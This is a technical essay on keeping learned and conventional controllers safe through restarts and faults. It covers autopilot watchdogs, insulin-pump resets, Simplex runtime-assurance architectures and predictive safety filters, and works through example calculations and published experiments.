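A restart can erase all of a controller's internal state at once. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot project, describes a hardware failure that stopped the main program loop of a small aeroplane's flight controller. The control surfaces and motor stayed at their last settings, and the aeroplane flew away. In response, the developers enabled a watchdog, a timer in the processor that forces a restart if the main loop stops.

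After a watchdog restart, the software skips the usual calibration of its gyroscopes, barometer and airspeed sensor so that it starts much faster. It restores the home position and the attitude (the aircraft's orientation) from a checkpoint saved less than 0.3 s before the failure. One user reported that even without the gyroscope calibration, the controller had to be kept still for a couple of seconds to finish starting after a reboot, which is impossible in flight. However, when the developers deliberately locked up an aircraft's processor, the aircraft was flying normally again within 3 s.

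A checkpoint becomes less accurate as the machine moves. In level flight the attitude changes little in 0.3 s, but an aircraft rolling at 200° per second turns through 60° in that time, and the checkpoint gets older during the restart. The developers warn that the restarted software will be unreliable for at least a few seconds if the aircraft is rolling or pitching quickly, and they recommend manual control until it recovers. A saved home position stays useful for much longer than a saved attitude, so a designer has to save different values at different intervals.

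The checkpoint is also incomplete. After a reset during an automatic mission, the software does not restore the aircraft's place in the list of waypoints and starts the mission again. The motor stays off until the pilot arms it. One user estimated that a flying wing cruising at 70 m could hit the ground six or seven seconds after a reset, so a 3 s recovery leaves the pilot little time to act. *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump*, a page in ArduPilot's manual, warns that the restart "may or may not save the vehicle".

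Some boards have a second processor that gives the pilot manual control while the main one restarts. This protects against a locked processor but not against every loss of state. The same software release fixed a fault in aircraft with several inertial sensors, each of which could support its own state estimate. If the sensor behind the active estimate failed, the software did not switch correctly to the working spare. A fixed-wing aircraft would then lose control of its attitude, and it would crash unless the pilot took over.

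Restoring a checkpoint can bring back the error that caused the restart. A mailing-list post, *The usual reason for a reboot*, recommends saving verified sensor readings rather than the state computed from them, because bad readings may already have corrupted that state. The advice is sensible, but the post reports no test of it. Recomputing the state takes longer than loading it, so a designer could load the checkpoint first and correct it as the software rechecks the readings.

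The previous plan is easier to preserve because it is only a list of timed actions. If the planner needs one second to restart and its last plan covers five, a separate processor can carry out the next second of the plan. The car does not react to new sensor data during that second, so the plan should slow the car or end in a stop. If the plan is lost, the solution guaranteed by the terminal-set argument still exists, but the optimiser has to find it without its usual starting guess. A planner like Emam and Gerdts's can also no longer fall back on the old plan.

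### Rebuilding a recurrent memory

The hidden state of a recurrent network is harder to repair, because engineers cannot read a position or a speed from it and correct the number. If a restart sets it to zero, the network acts as if the drive had just begun. A state that survives can also be wrong. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the hidden state accumulates an agent's whole history, so unfamiliar observations could damage it irreparably unless the designer resets it at regular intervals. But each reset erases useful memory and may come just before an emergency. One way to avoid this is to run a second copy of the network and switch to it only after it has built up a fresh memory.

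Researchers in reinforcement learning met a similar problem in training. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the training program draws short sequences. A sequence may start in the middle of a game, so a recurrent network needs a hidden state to go with its first observation. Setting that state to zero gives the network a memory it would not have had during play. The program can instead save the hidden state along with the observations, but training keeps changing the network's weights, and a saved state may represent something different under the new weights.

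Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and developed a training strategy that quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) describes the strategy's two techniques, the stored state and burn-in. Burn-in feeds the network the opening observations of a sequence to build up its memory before the part that matters. The 2025 work uses sequences of 160 observations, whose early part has much the same effect as burn-in. *Investigating Action Encodings* tried adjusting the saved state to reduce the training error, and found little difference from using the stale state.

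These experiments concern training, but burn-in can also work after a restart. The machine keeps its latest observations in memory that survives the restart and runs them through the network before returning it to control. At ten observations a second, 160 observations cover 16 s. If the network takes 2 ms to process each one, rebuilding its internal state takes 0.32 s, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 4.8 m. Here the weights have not changed, so a saved state is out of date only because the surroundings have changed since the checkpoint. Replaying the observations made since then can bring it up to date.

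The number of observations needed for burn-in depends on how fast the effect of the network's starting value fades. If the effect of a wrong start is multiplied by λ at every step, a fraction λᵏ remains after k steps. With λ = 0.9, the effect falls below 1% after 44 steps, or 4.4 s at ten observations a second. This calculation applies only to networks that meet the fading-memory conditions that Schoellig and colleagues describe. In other networks, the effect of a wrong start may persist however long the burn-in lasts. Replaying observations that damaged the internal state will also damage it again, so they need the same checks as readings used to rebuild a state estimate.

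### Slow memories and the insulin pump

Adapted parameters change slowly and can take a long time to relearn. Suppose a car has learned that a slippery road halves its braking, and a restart brings back the default for a dry road. The planner then underestimates the stopping distance, by almost 19 m in the earlier example of a slippery patch. Driving gently does little to reveal the error, because the limit of a tyre's grip can be detected only when the car brakes or steers fairly hard. After a reset, it is safer for the car to start with the low grip value and raise it as evidence of better grip comes in.

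Insulin pumps have the same problem over hours rather than seconds. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background dose, called basal insulin, every five minutes. ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, compared five such systems. Three act on a glucose forecast, which reaches 30 minutes ahead in Tandem's pumps, 60 minutes in the Omnipod 5 and six hours in the twiist. Insulin keeps working for hours after a dose, so a pump must also keep a record of how much is still active, called the insulin on board.

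According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Pump Reset Alarm* (2023), a reset of the company's t:slim X2 pump stops all insulin delivery and sets the insulin on board to zero, although the insulin is still in the patient's body. If a patient received 6 units an hour ago and the insulin wears off evenly over five hours, about 4.8 units are still active. If the patient's glucose calls for a 3-unit correction, a calculator that counts the earlier dose recommends no more insulin, but after the reset it recommends all 3 units. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL, the extra dose lowers it by a further 90 mg/dL, which can be dangerous.

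The manufacturer tells users not to rely on the displayed count after a reset and to ask their clinician how long to wait. It also warns them not to depend on the alert for too much insulin in one hour until 60 minutes after the reset. That alert uses the record of recent doses, so the reset weakens it as well as the dose calculation, and a safety check that must work right after a restart needs its own copy of that record.

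Pumps from other makers have similar gaps. Medtronic's *Active Insulin cleared* says that new dose calculations leave out insulin tracked before the restart. Deleting the count is correct, however, if a user practised giving doses before filling the pump with insulin, because those doses never reached the body. MiniMed's *Clearing active insulin* tells the user to clear them. Clearing them also erases the record of the total daily dose, from which the MiniMed 780G calculates its automatic basal rate.

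Waiting can make the count of active insulin reliable again, even if the lost record is not recovered. *Daily Life*, part of the documentation for an open-source insulin system, gives one strategy for a leak that leaves the user unsure how much insulin reached the body. The user fixes the leak and pauses automation for five hours, or for as long as that patient's insulin acts. By then the insulin in question has worn off and no longer affects the count. Medtronic's *SmartGuard™ Feature* describes a system that likewise blocks automation during a five-hour warm-up and requires a new blood glucose reading before automation resumes.

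Losing the glucose signal leaves the record of doses intact but removes the measurement that corrects the forecast. The five systems handle this differently:

| System | What it does without sensor data | How full automation returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Switches to the programmed basal rate after 20 minutes | Automatically with the signal |
| Omnipod 5 | Gives a basal rate set by its algorithm after 20 minutes | Automatically with the signal |
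| twiist | After more than 15 minutes, returns to the programmed rate within 30 minutes | Automatically with the signal |
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a basal rate set by its algorithm, then switches to manual mode if the user enters no blood reading in time | After the user enters a blood reading |
| iLet | Doses from blood readings that the user enters, for up to 72 hours, then stops delivering insulin | When the sensor reconnects |

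The programmed rate does not depend on the algorithm, but it may be out of date. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a poorly set rate can expose patients to prolonged high or low glucose when automation fails. The Tandem and twiist systems normally adjust the programmed rate every five minutes, but these corrections stop when the pump falls back on that rate. A rate set by the algorithm is probably more recent, but it carries over any error in what the algorithm has learned. To limit the risk from an outdated programmed rate, Tandem's pump gives no more than 3 units an hour until the connection returns, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*. This cap prevents the largest overdoses, but a wrong setting below it can still harm a patient who normally needs 0.5 units an hour.

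### Changing controllers without a jump

When one controller replaces another, the new one may lack the memory behind the last command. An integrator, which adds up past errors so that a controller can cancel a steady disturbance, shows why this matters. A simple speed controller might set the throttle to

> u = K · e + I,

where e is the difference between the desired and actual speed, K is a fixed gain and I is the integrator's value. Suppose the car is holding its speed on a long hill with the throttle at 30%. The error is zero, so all 30% comes from I. If a restart sets I to zero, the throttle closes, and the car slows until enough error has accumulated to open it again.

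Too much accumulated error is also harmful. A controller on standby can keep accumulating error that it cannot correct, which engineers call wind-up, and its first command after taking over may then be far too large. INAV, another open-source flight controller, had a related problem in flight. According to its version 8 release notes, the integrator made aeroplanes bounce back after a sharp roll or pitch. The developers fixed this by weakening the controller's corrections while the pilot moves the stick.

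For a smooth takeover, the new controller sets its integrator so that its first command equals the last one from the old controller:

> I = u_last − K · e.

If the throttle was at 30% and the new controller's error term contributes 10%, the integral term I starts at 20%. The command then changes gradually as the error changes. The standby controller has to repeat this calculation every cycle because it may have to take over without warning. The same method works for handing control back, once the rules allow it.

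In an emergency, however, a smooth takeover can preserve the command that caused the danger. If the failed controller had opened the throttle fully, the fallback should close it at once. A car at 15 m/s also needs about 3.7 m more to stop if its braking builds up evenly to 6 m/s² over half a second instead of reaching that level immediately. Uber's original jerk limit had a similar effect. The fallback can therefore reasonably match the steering command, since a sudden steering change could start a skid, but let the brakes respond as fast as the tyres allow.

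A fallback with a recurrent network has no single integrator to adjust. To keep it ready while it is on standby, engineers can feed it every observation and the commands that the machine actually carries out.

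## View one: a simpler controller stands ready to take over

A learned driving policy can have millions of weights, and no test covers every scene it will meet. A fallback that only brakes is simple enough for engineers to prove under what conditions it works. Supporters of the first view therefore leave the learned controller unverified and concentrate on verifying two small components, the fallback and the runtime monitor that hands control to the fallback. If both are correct, the machine stays within its limits whatever the learned controller does.

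### Why verify only the small components

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s. Its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software safely while the system was running, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025). In aviation, the broader term is run time assurance, which covers any component that monitors a controller and overrides its unsafe commands.

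In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue for pairing a learned controller with a monitor and a simpler fallback. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log that many hours, and the count would restart each time engineers retrained the network. A proof about the monitor and the fallback avoids this problem because it does not become harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller.

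The extra components can also fail, give attackers more to target, and need separate testing. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding them where a simple controller could do the whole job, and do not consider them a substitute for some confidence in the learned controller.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It backs up a human pilot, whom engineers cannot verify any more than they can a learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for a recovery. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet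 (900 m) above the ground.

The monitor repeatedly simulates this recovery from the aircraft's present state and checks the resulting path, with a buffer, against a stored terrain map. If the path meets the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it because they learn to recover the same way.

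Engineers can also compute the recoverable set beforehand and have the monitor check whether the current state is in it. The check is fast, but computing the set becomes intractable for machines with many state variables. Simulating the recovery in flight is easier and handles a changing environment better, although the forecast becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study of when an intervention becomes a nuisance, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.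 Intervening this late leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position, so the buffer has to absorb them.

### When the monitor has to switch

The car in the running example travels at 15 m/s, and its fallback needs 26.25 m to stop. Suppose the monitor measures the gap every T = 0.1 s, and the current gap is 27 m. The state is still recoverable, but if the learned controller keeps control, the gap will be 25.5 m at the next check, which is too short to stop in. The monitor therefore has to check whether the state will still be recoverable one decision period later.

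Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, write this as a condition on the proposed command. If R is the fallback's recoverable set, the monitor passes the command u in state x only if

> f(x, u) ∈ R,

and otherwise the fallback takes over. For a car that holds its speed and has a gap d to the obstacle, this means

> d − vT ≥ vτ + v²/(2a), so d ≥ 1.5 + 26.25 = 27.75 m.

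The rule keeps the car safe by induction. Whenever the state is in R, the fallback's command keeps it there, and the monitor accepts the learned controller's command only if that command does too. A car that starts in R therefore stays in R, as long as the model is accurate and the sensors measure the state correctly.

A monitor without access to the command must allow for the worst possible one. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² during the 0.1 s, it would reach 15.3 m/s, and the switching distance would rise to about 28.7 m. If the model is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the machine might reach within the period and require them all to lie in R.

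Engineers can often prove only part of R safe, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proved region and enlarge it during operation. When the learned controller's next action would leave the region, their program tries to prove that the fallback would also be safe from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds that state to the region. They tested this on a simulated racing car whose fallback steered to the centre of the track and stopped. The program needed many proofs on the first lap but only about 40 on later ones. The ordinary switching test took about 10 ms, but a new proof took up to a second. That is too slow for an emergency, so the fallback has to take over first and the proof has to be done afterwards.

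### Rapid switching and hand-back

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control until a person re-enables the learned controller. Under this rule, every false alarm in a driverless car would end the trip.

The simplest alternative is to hand control back as soon as the alarm clears, but the two controllers may then alternate rapidly. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The fallback closed the inflow whenever the tanks were about to overflow, and the main controller reopened it as soon as there was room for a little more water. Such switching wears out valves and brakes, and passengers in a car would feel every change.

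The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for hand-back than for takeover. Phan and colleagues used it for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returns control only when the clearance is at least 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five time steps at top speed, so the fallback cannot be needed again for at least four steps. For other machines, they simulated the learned controller several steps ahead and handed back control only if it would not trigger another takeover in that time.

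Phan and colleagues point out that the rule for handing control back to the learned controller does not affect safety, because the monitor can always switch to the simpler controller again. This holds if the monitor works, but handing back early makes the machine rely on the monitor more often. Being far from the edge of the envelope is also not enough reason to hand back control if the original fault remains. If a car's camera was blocked, the camera needs a clear view and the learned controller needs an up-to-date internal state before it takes over again.

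### Retraining after a takeover

The Neural Simplex Architecture also trains the network while the fallback is in control. The network still outputs commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A program simulates each command for one step, penalises it heavily if it would take the machine out of the recoverable set, and updates the network. The safety proof does not depend on the result of this training, because the monitor applies the same checks to the retrained network as to the old one.

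Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for about 71,000 time steps, and the network was updated once at each of those steps. The researchers then tested the old and new networks without a fallback from the same 1,000 positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test mainly shows that the network corrected its mistakes in a familiar setting.

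The researchers also simulated an insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained network. The fallback stopped insulin delivery, and the monitor forecast whether glucose would still fall too low. The network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. "Recoverable" referred only to low glucose. The monitor did not check for high glucose, which a long interruption of insulin can cause.

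A network's safety can depend on which command it learns from after one of its own is rejected. In a test that involved keeping a pendulum upright, researchers trained some networks on the fallback's command and others on the rejected command with a penalty attached. The first group issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while the second issued none. Training only on safe commands had apparently given the first group no examples of what to avoid.

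Retraining can correct mistakes that recur, but a rare emergency may happen only once, so the fallback has to handle it with the capabilities it already has.

### Planning the hand-back

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods for takeover and hand-back. A takeover has to be quick, so a small network compares the expected speed and collision risk of the two controllers one step ahead. Hand-back can take longer because the fallback is already driving, so the system simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and adds a penalty for repeated switching. It allows hand-back only on stretches such as main roads and motorways, not at junctions or roundabouts.

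Tests of the method ran in the CARLA simulator, with a camera-based learned driver and CARLA's own autopilot as the fallback. Each setup drove four tracks 30 times. In one set of tests, the centre camera became permanently blocked at a random moment. The table gives the total number of runs that each setup failed to complete.

| Setup | Failures in 120 runs, no camera fault | Failures in 120 runs, blocked camera |
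|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 32 | 72 |
| Autopilot alone | 30 | 30 |
| Simplex without hand-back | 31 | 31 |
| Simplex with one-step hand-back rule | 3 | 33 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 |

Looking ahead made little difference to the number of failures when the cameras worked, but a large difference when a camera was blocked. With working cameras, Dynamic Simplex's median trip also took 27 to 39% less time than that of Simplex without hand-back on the three tracks that both could complete.

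On the fourth track, the autopilot failed every time. So did Simplex without hand-back, which had 30 of its 31 failures there. The "safety controller" was unsafe on that road, so staying with it was the wrong choice. The takeover decision has no proof behind it either, because it is made by a network trained on simulated drives. Luo and colleagues assume that engineers will add verified switching conditions before real use. Their results therefore support careful hand-back more than they support the original Simplex guarantee.

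### Checking the fallback while the machine runs

If engineers cannot prove in advance that a fallback is safe, they can check each of its plans before the machine relies on it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do this in every decision period:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of commands intended to bring the machine into a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.
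3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it, and the machine carries out the learned controller's command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle and the learned controller proposes to hold its speed for another 0.1 s. The fallback adds braking, and the simulation shows the car stopping 2.25 m short of the obstacle, so the monitor accepts the plan. If the fallback's software crashes a moment later, the car can still carry out the stored braking commands. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor's check is correct. (Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, two kinds of safety filter, rest on a similar idea.)

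The test used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other from the edge of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The baseline used these networks directly, while the new monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
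| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only as much as needed to meet the 1,500-foot limit.

The monitor's checks take computing time. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 s, much longer than the 2 s between the system's decisions. For seven robots with much simpler dynamics, the monitor needed only about 1.5 ms, even when it allowed for errors in their measured positions and speeds. If a check is late, the machine follows the stored sequence, so the delay is not dangerous in itself, but it prevents the learned controller from operating the machine.

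### When the monitor and the fallback share the fault

All these guarantees assume that the monitor's estimate of the state is correct. Suppose a faulty sensor overstates the gap to the obstacle by 6 m. The monitor then switches at a measured gap of 27.75 m, when the real gap is 21.75 m. After the half-second delay, the car has 14.25 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), even though the monitor and controllers have followed their rules.

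The same weakness affects fallback layers for learned driving planners. An early example, SafetyNet (2021), used hand-written rules to check whether a planned trajectory was physically possible and free of collisions. The paper reported 95% fewer collisions than with the learned planner alone. We cannot tell from that percentage how many collisions remained, and such rules cannot protect an object that perception has missed.

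If the learned controller and the monitor share even a small fraction of their failures, most of the benefit of having both can be lost. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million obstacles. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as fog that blinds both, they fail together about once in 10,000 obstacles, which is 100 times as often.

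Defenders of Simplex reply that the monitor should have its own sources of information. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a taxiing system from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance, one from GPS, one from the painted line in camera images, and one from inertial sensors. The system relies on the monitor with the highest confidence and can slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

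The developers trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but they are not fully independent. The vision monitor corrects the GPS position, and the inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two, so an error can spread between them.

Separate hardware protects against other shared faults. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on their own computers, so that they cannot crash the operating system the monitor depends on. The monitor also has to detect when its own inputs fail. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its readings are plausible. Without these checks, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore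 does not intervene if a system it depends on has failed. An F-16 still has a pilot to fly it, but a driverless car needs another fallback that works without the failed sensor.

Cofer also asks whether the monitor and the fallback can be simpler than the network they guard. They can be for taxiing aircraft, because GPS and a runway map give the aircraft's position without the need to interpret images. On a city street, recognising a pedestrian and predicting where they will walk may take another learned system, which would be as hard to verify as the first. A simpler monitor could use radar or lidar to detect anything in the car's path without identifying it, but it would also brake for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

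## View two: a filter corrects each command before it is carried out

When a plastic bag drifts across the road, a Simplex monitor can either leave the learned controller in charge or switch to a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s². A safety filter can also apply any command in between. If the learned controller's command is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one.

In the earlier example of a car 27 m from the obstacle, a Simplex monitor has to brake fully, because the car would no longer be recoverable if it held its speed until the next check. But braking at about 2.5 m/s² for that 0.1 s is enough to keep it recoverable. (This calculation assumes that the filter's command takes effect at once, and keeps the fallback's half-second delay as a reserve.)

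Supporters of filters argue that a small correction preserves whatever the learned controller is doing well. If it is steering correctly round a cyclist but driving too fast, the filter can reduce the speed and leave the steering alone. The learned controller also stays in control throughout, so engineers don't have to design a way to hand control back to it. The filter checks each command separately and stops correcting once the commands are safe again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, add that keeping a machine safe is generally a simpler problem than controlling it well. Engineers can therefore build one filter and use it with any controller, including a network that is still learning or a human driver.

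However, a small correction can lead to a large one. After braking at 2.5 m/s² for 0.1 s, the car is at the edge of the recoverable set, and the next correction has to be about 5 m/s². Filters differ in how they find this edge and how early they start to correct.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible envelope in advance. For every state x, it finds the best result that any sequence of commands could achieve:

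> V(x) = the largest value, over all command sequences, of the smallest future margin to any limit.

For the car 20 m from the obstacle, V is 1.25 m, because immediate full braking would stop it 1.25 m short of the obstacle. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set. The filter passes every command until V falls almost to zero, then applies the command that does most to raise V.

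If V is exact, no other filter can safely allow more freedom. But the usual algorithms compute V on a grid of states, and the grid grows very quickly with the number of state variables. For a pendulum with two variables, Wabersich and colleagues computed V on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, a car model with six variables would need 10¹² points. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) puts the practical limit at three or four variables. The computation also assumes fixed limits, so the stored values become wrong if a load falls onto the road.

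### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, or CBF, describes a smaller envelope by a formula h(x), which is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form, the condition is

> dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where the designer chooses the constant γ > 0. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

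For most machines, the state changes at a rate p(x) + G(x)u, where only the second part depends on the command u. The condition is then linear in u, and the filter can find the permitted command nearest to the proposed command u_L by solving

> minimise over u ∈ U: ‖u − u_L‖²
>
> subject to: ∇h(x) · (p(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

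For the car, a suitable h is the room left over after the fallback's stopping distance:

> h = d − vτ − v²/(2a).

Let u be the car's acceleration. The gap d then changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so the condition becomes

> u ≤ (γh − v) / (τ + v/a).

With γ = 1 per second, a car that is travelling at 15 m/s has these limits:

| Gap to the obstacle | Spare room h | Highest permitted acceleration |
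|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 18.75 m | +1.25 m/s² |
| 41.25 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 33.75 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller proposes to hold its speed, the filter starts to brake gently at 41.25 m, whereas the Simplex monitor applies full braking only at 27.75 m. With γ = 2 per second, the filter starts at 33.75 m and must then brake more sharply. The designer therefore has to choose between early, gentle corrections and late, hard ones.

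The main difficulty is finding h. In this example, the filter never requires more than 6 m/s², so the brakes can always deliver it. The distance d alone would be a poor choice for h because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the present acceleration. The filter could then detect that the car was too fast, but no command would satisfy the condition. How to construct h systematically for complex machines with limited actuators is an open research question, according to Wabersich and colleagues.

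### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the whole envelope. It uses MPC to search for a safe plan from the present state, but minimises the change to the proposed command instead of a cost such as travel time. In the notation used earlier for MPC, the filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced in 2018 solves

> minimise over u₀, …, uₙ₋₁: ‖u_L − u₀‖
>
> subject to: the same constraints as in MPC.

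In each cycle, it works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes the command u_L.
2. The filter searches for n actions that keep the machine within its limits and bring it into the terminal set Ω, where a known control law can keep it safe indefinitely. Of all such plans, it chooses one whose first action is nearest to u_L. If a safe plan can start with u_L itself, the command passes unchanged.
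3. The machine carries out the first action, and the filter stores the rest of the plan.
4. If the next search finds no plan of full length, the filter accepts one that is a step shorter. The rest of the last valid plan always qualifies. If the searches keep failing, the machine follows that plan into Ω, and the known control law takes over.

In normal operation the machine follows the learned controller and need not enter Ω. The filter only ensures that Ω stays reachable. For the car, Ω could contain the states in which it is stopped and clear of other road users. The plan can also combine braking with steering, so the filter may find a way into Ω where a fallback that only brakes would fail.

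The safety proof resembles the terminal-set argument for MPC. After the first action of a valid plan, the machine is within its limits and the rest of the plan still leads into Ω. The filter therefore has a safe plan at every later step, whatever command the learned controller outputs.

The proof requires a valid plan at the start, a correct state estimate, a terminal set that is actually safe, a model that is accurate along the plan, and limits that do not change. It still holds if the optimiser is slow, because the machine can follow the old plan while it waits for a new one, but it fails if a new obstacle appears in the path of the old plan.

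To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for states further ahead. They reduce each limit i steps ahead by the fraction

> εᵢ = ε(1 − rⁱ)/(1 − r),

where ε sets the size of the first reduction and r, between 0 and 1, is smaller the faster feedback can correct a deviation from the plan. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.9, a limit of 2 m from the centre of the lane shrinks to 1.98 m one step ahead and about 1.87 m ten steps ahead, but never below 1.8 m. The filter also confines its plans to states and actions for which the model's likely error is small enough. The proof then guarantees safety at all steps together with a probability that the designer chooses, provided that the error estimates are right.

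Wabersich and colleagues compared the main designs on a simulated pendulum balanced upright. For six seconds, the proposed command was full torque, with its direction reversing every two seconds. All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits. A simple switch between the proposed command and a safe controller made the torque jump rapidly back and forth, and it allowed only a small part of the safe set. The reachability filter allowed a much larger part, with fewer jumps. The control barrier function (CBF) filter gave a smooth torque but a smaller envelope than reachability. A predictive filter that looked 20 steps (1 s) ahead combined a smooth torque with a large envelope, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. When it looked only two steps ahead, it made larger total corrections than any other filter.

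The researchers also computed what an ideal filter would do if it had every future command in advance. It overrode the commands for just under two seconds at the start and then stopped correcting them. Its total correction was far smaller than any other filter's. Changing each command as little as possible can therefore lead to much more correction overall than necessary, because a real filter has no access to future commands.

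### Tests on a miniature racetrack

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tested a predictive filter on a physical 1:28 scale car, on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps ahead, so each plan covered 0.75 s. Its terminal set contained states near the centre line from which a simple controller could follow the track at a constant speed.

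In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick. While they drove sensibly, the filter changed the commands very little. When they deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall, the filter corrected both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second experiment, a small neural network learned to race by imitating an MPC expert. The researchers let the network drive, labelled each state it reached with the expert's action, and trained it again on the enlarged data. In the first round, the network tried to cut corners and the filter intervened several times per lap. After a few rounds, the filter made almost no major interventions. It let the network make mistakes on a physical car and learn from them without crashing.

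The theoretical guarantee covered less than the experiments showed. Tearle and colleagues let the optimiser exceed the track limits at a penalty so that it always had a solution. Their proof for the terminal set covered stretches of constant curvature but not the points where the curvature changes, although they found that the controller worked at these points in practice. The track was fixed and empty, and an external motion-capture system measured the car's position. The experiments support the claim that a filter can be fast and permissive enough for aggressive driving, but they did not include a sudden event.

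### Recovery from outside the envelope

A gust of wind or a collision can push a machine into a state where the filter's optimisation problem is infeasible, just when a command is most needed. Following the rest of the last plan may not help either, because it starts from the state the machine would have been in without the push.

When no plan satisfies every limit, the usual remedy is to soften the limits. The filter first finds the smallest total violation any plan can achieve. Among the plans with that violation, it then chooses the one whose first action is nearest to the proposed command. This always gives an answer but does not guarantee recovery, because the smallest violation may stay the same from one step to the next. For example, if a car is outside its lane, its return may be delayed at every step.

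In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger change the softened problem so that the violation has to shrink. Let ξᵢ be the amount by which a plan breaks the limits i steps ahead. They define

> h_PB(x) = the smallest value, over all plans, of ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξₙ₋₁‖ + αξₙ,

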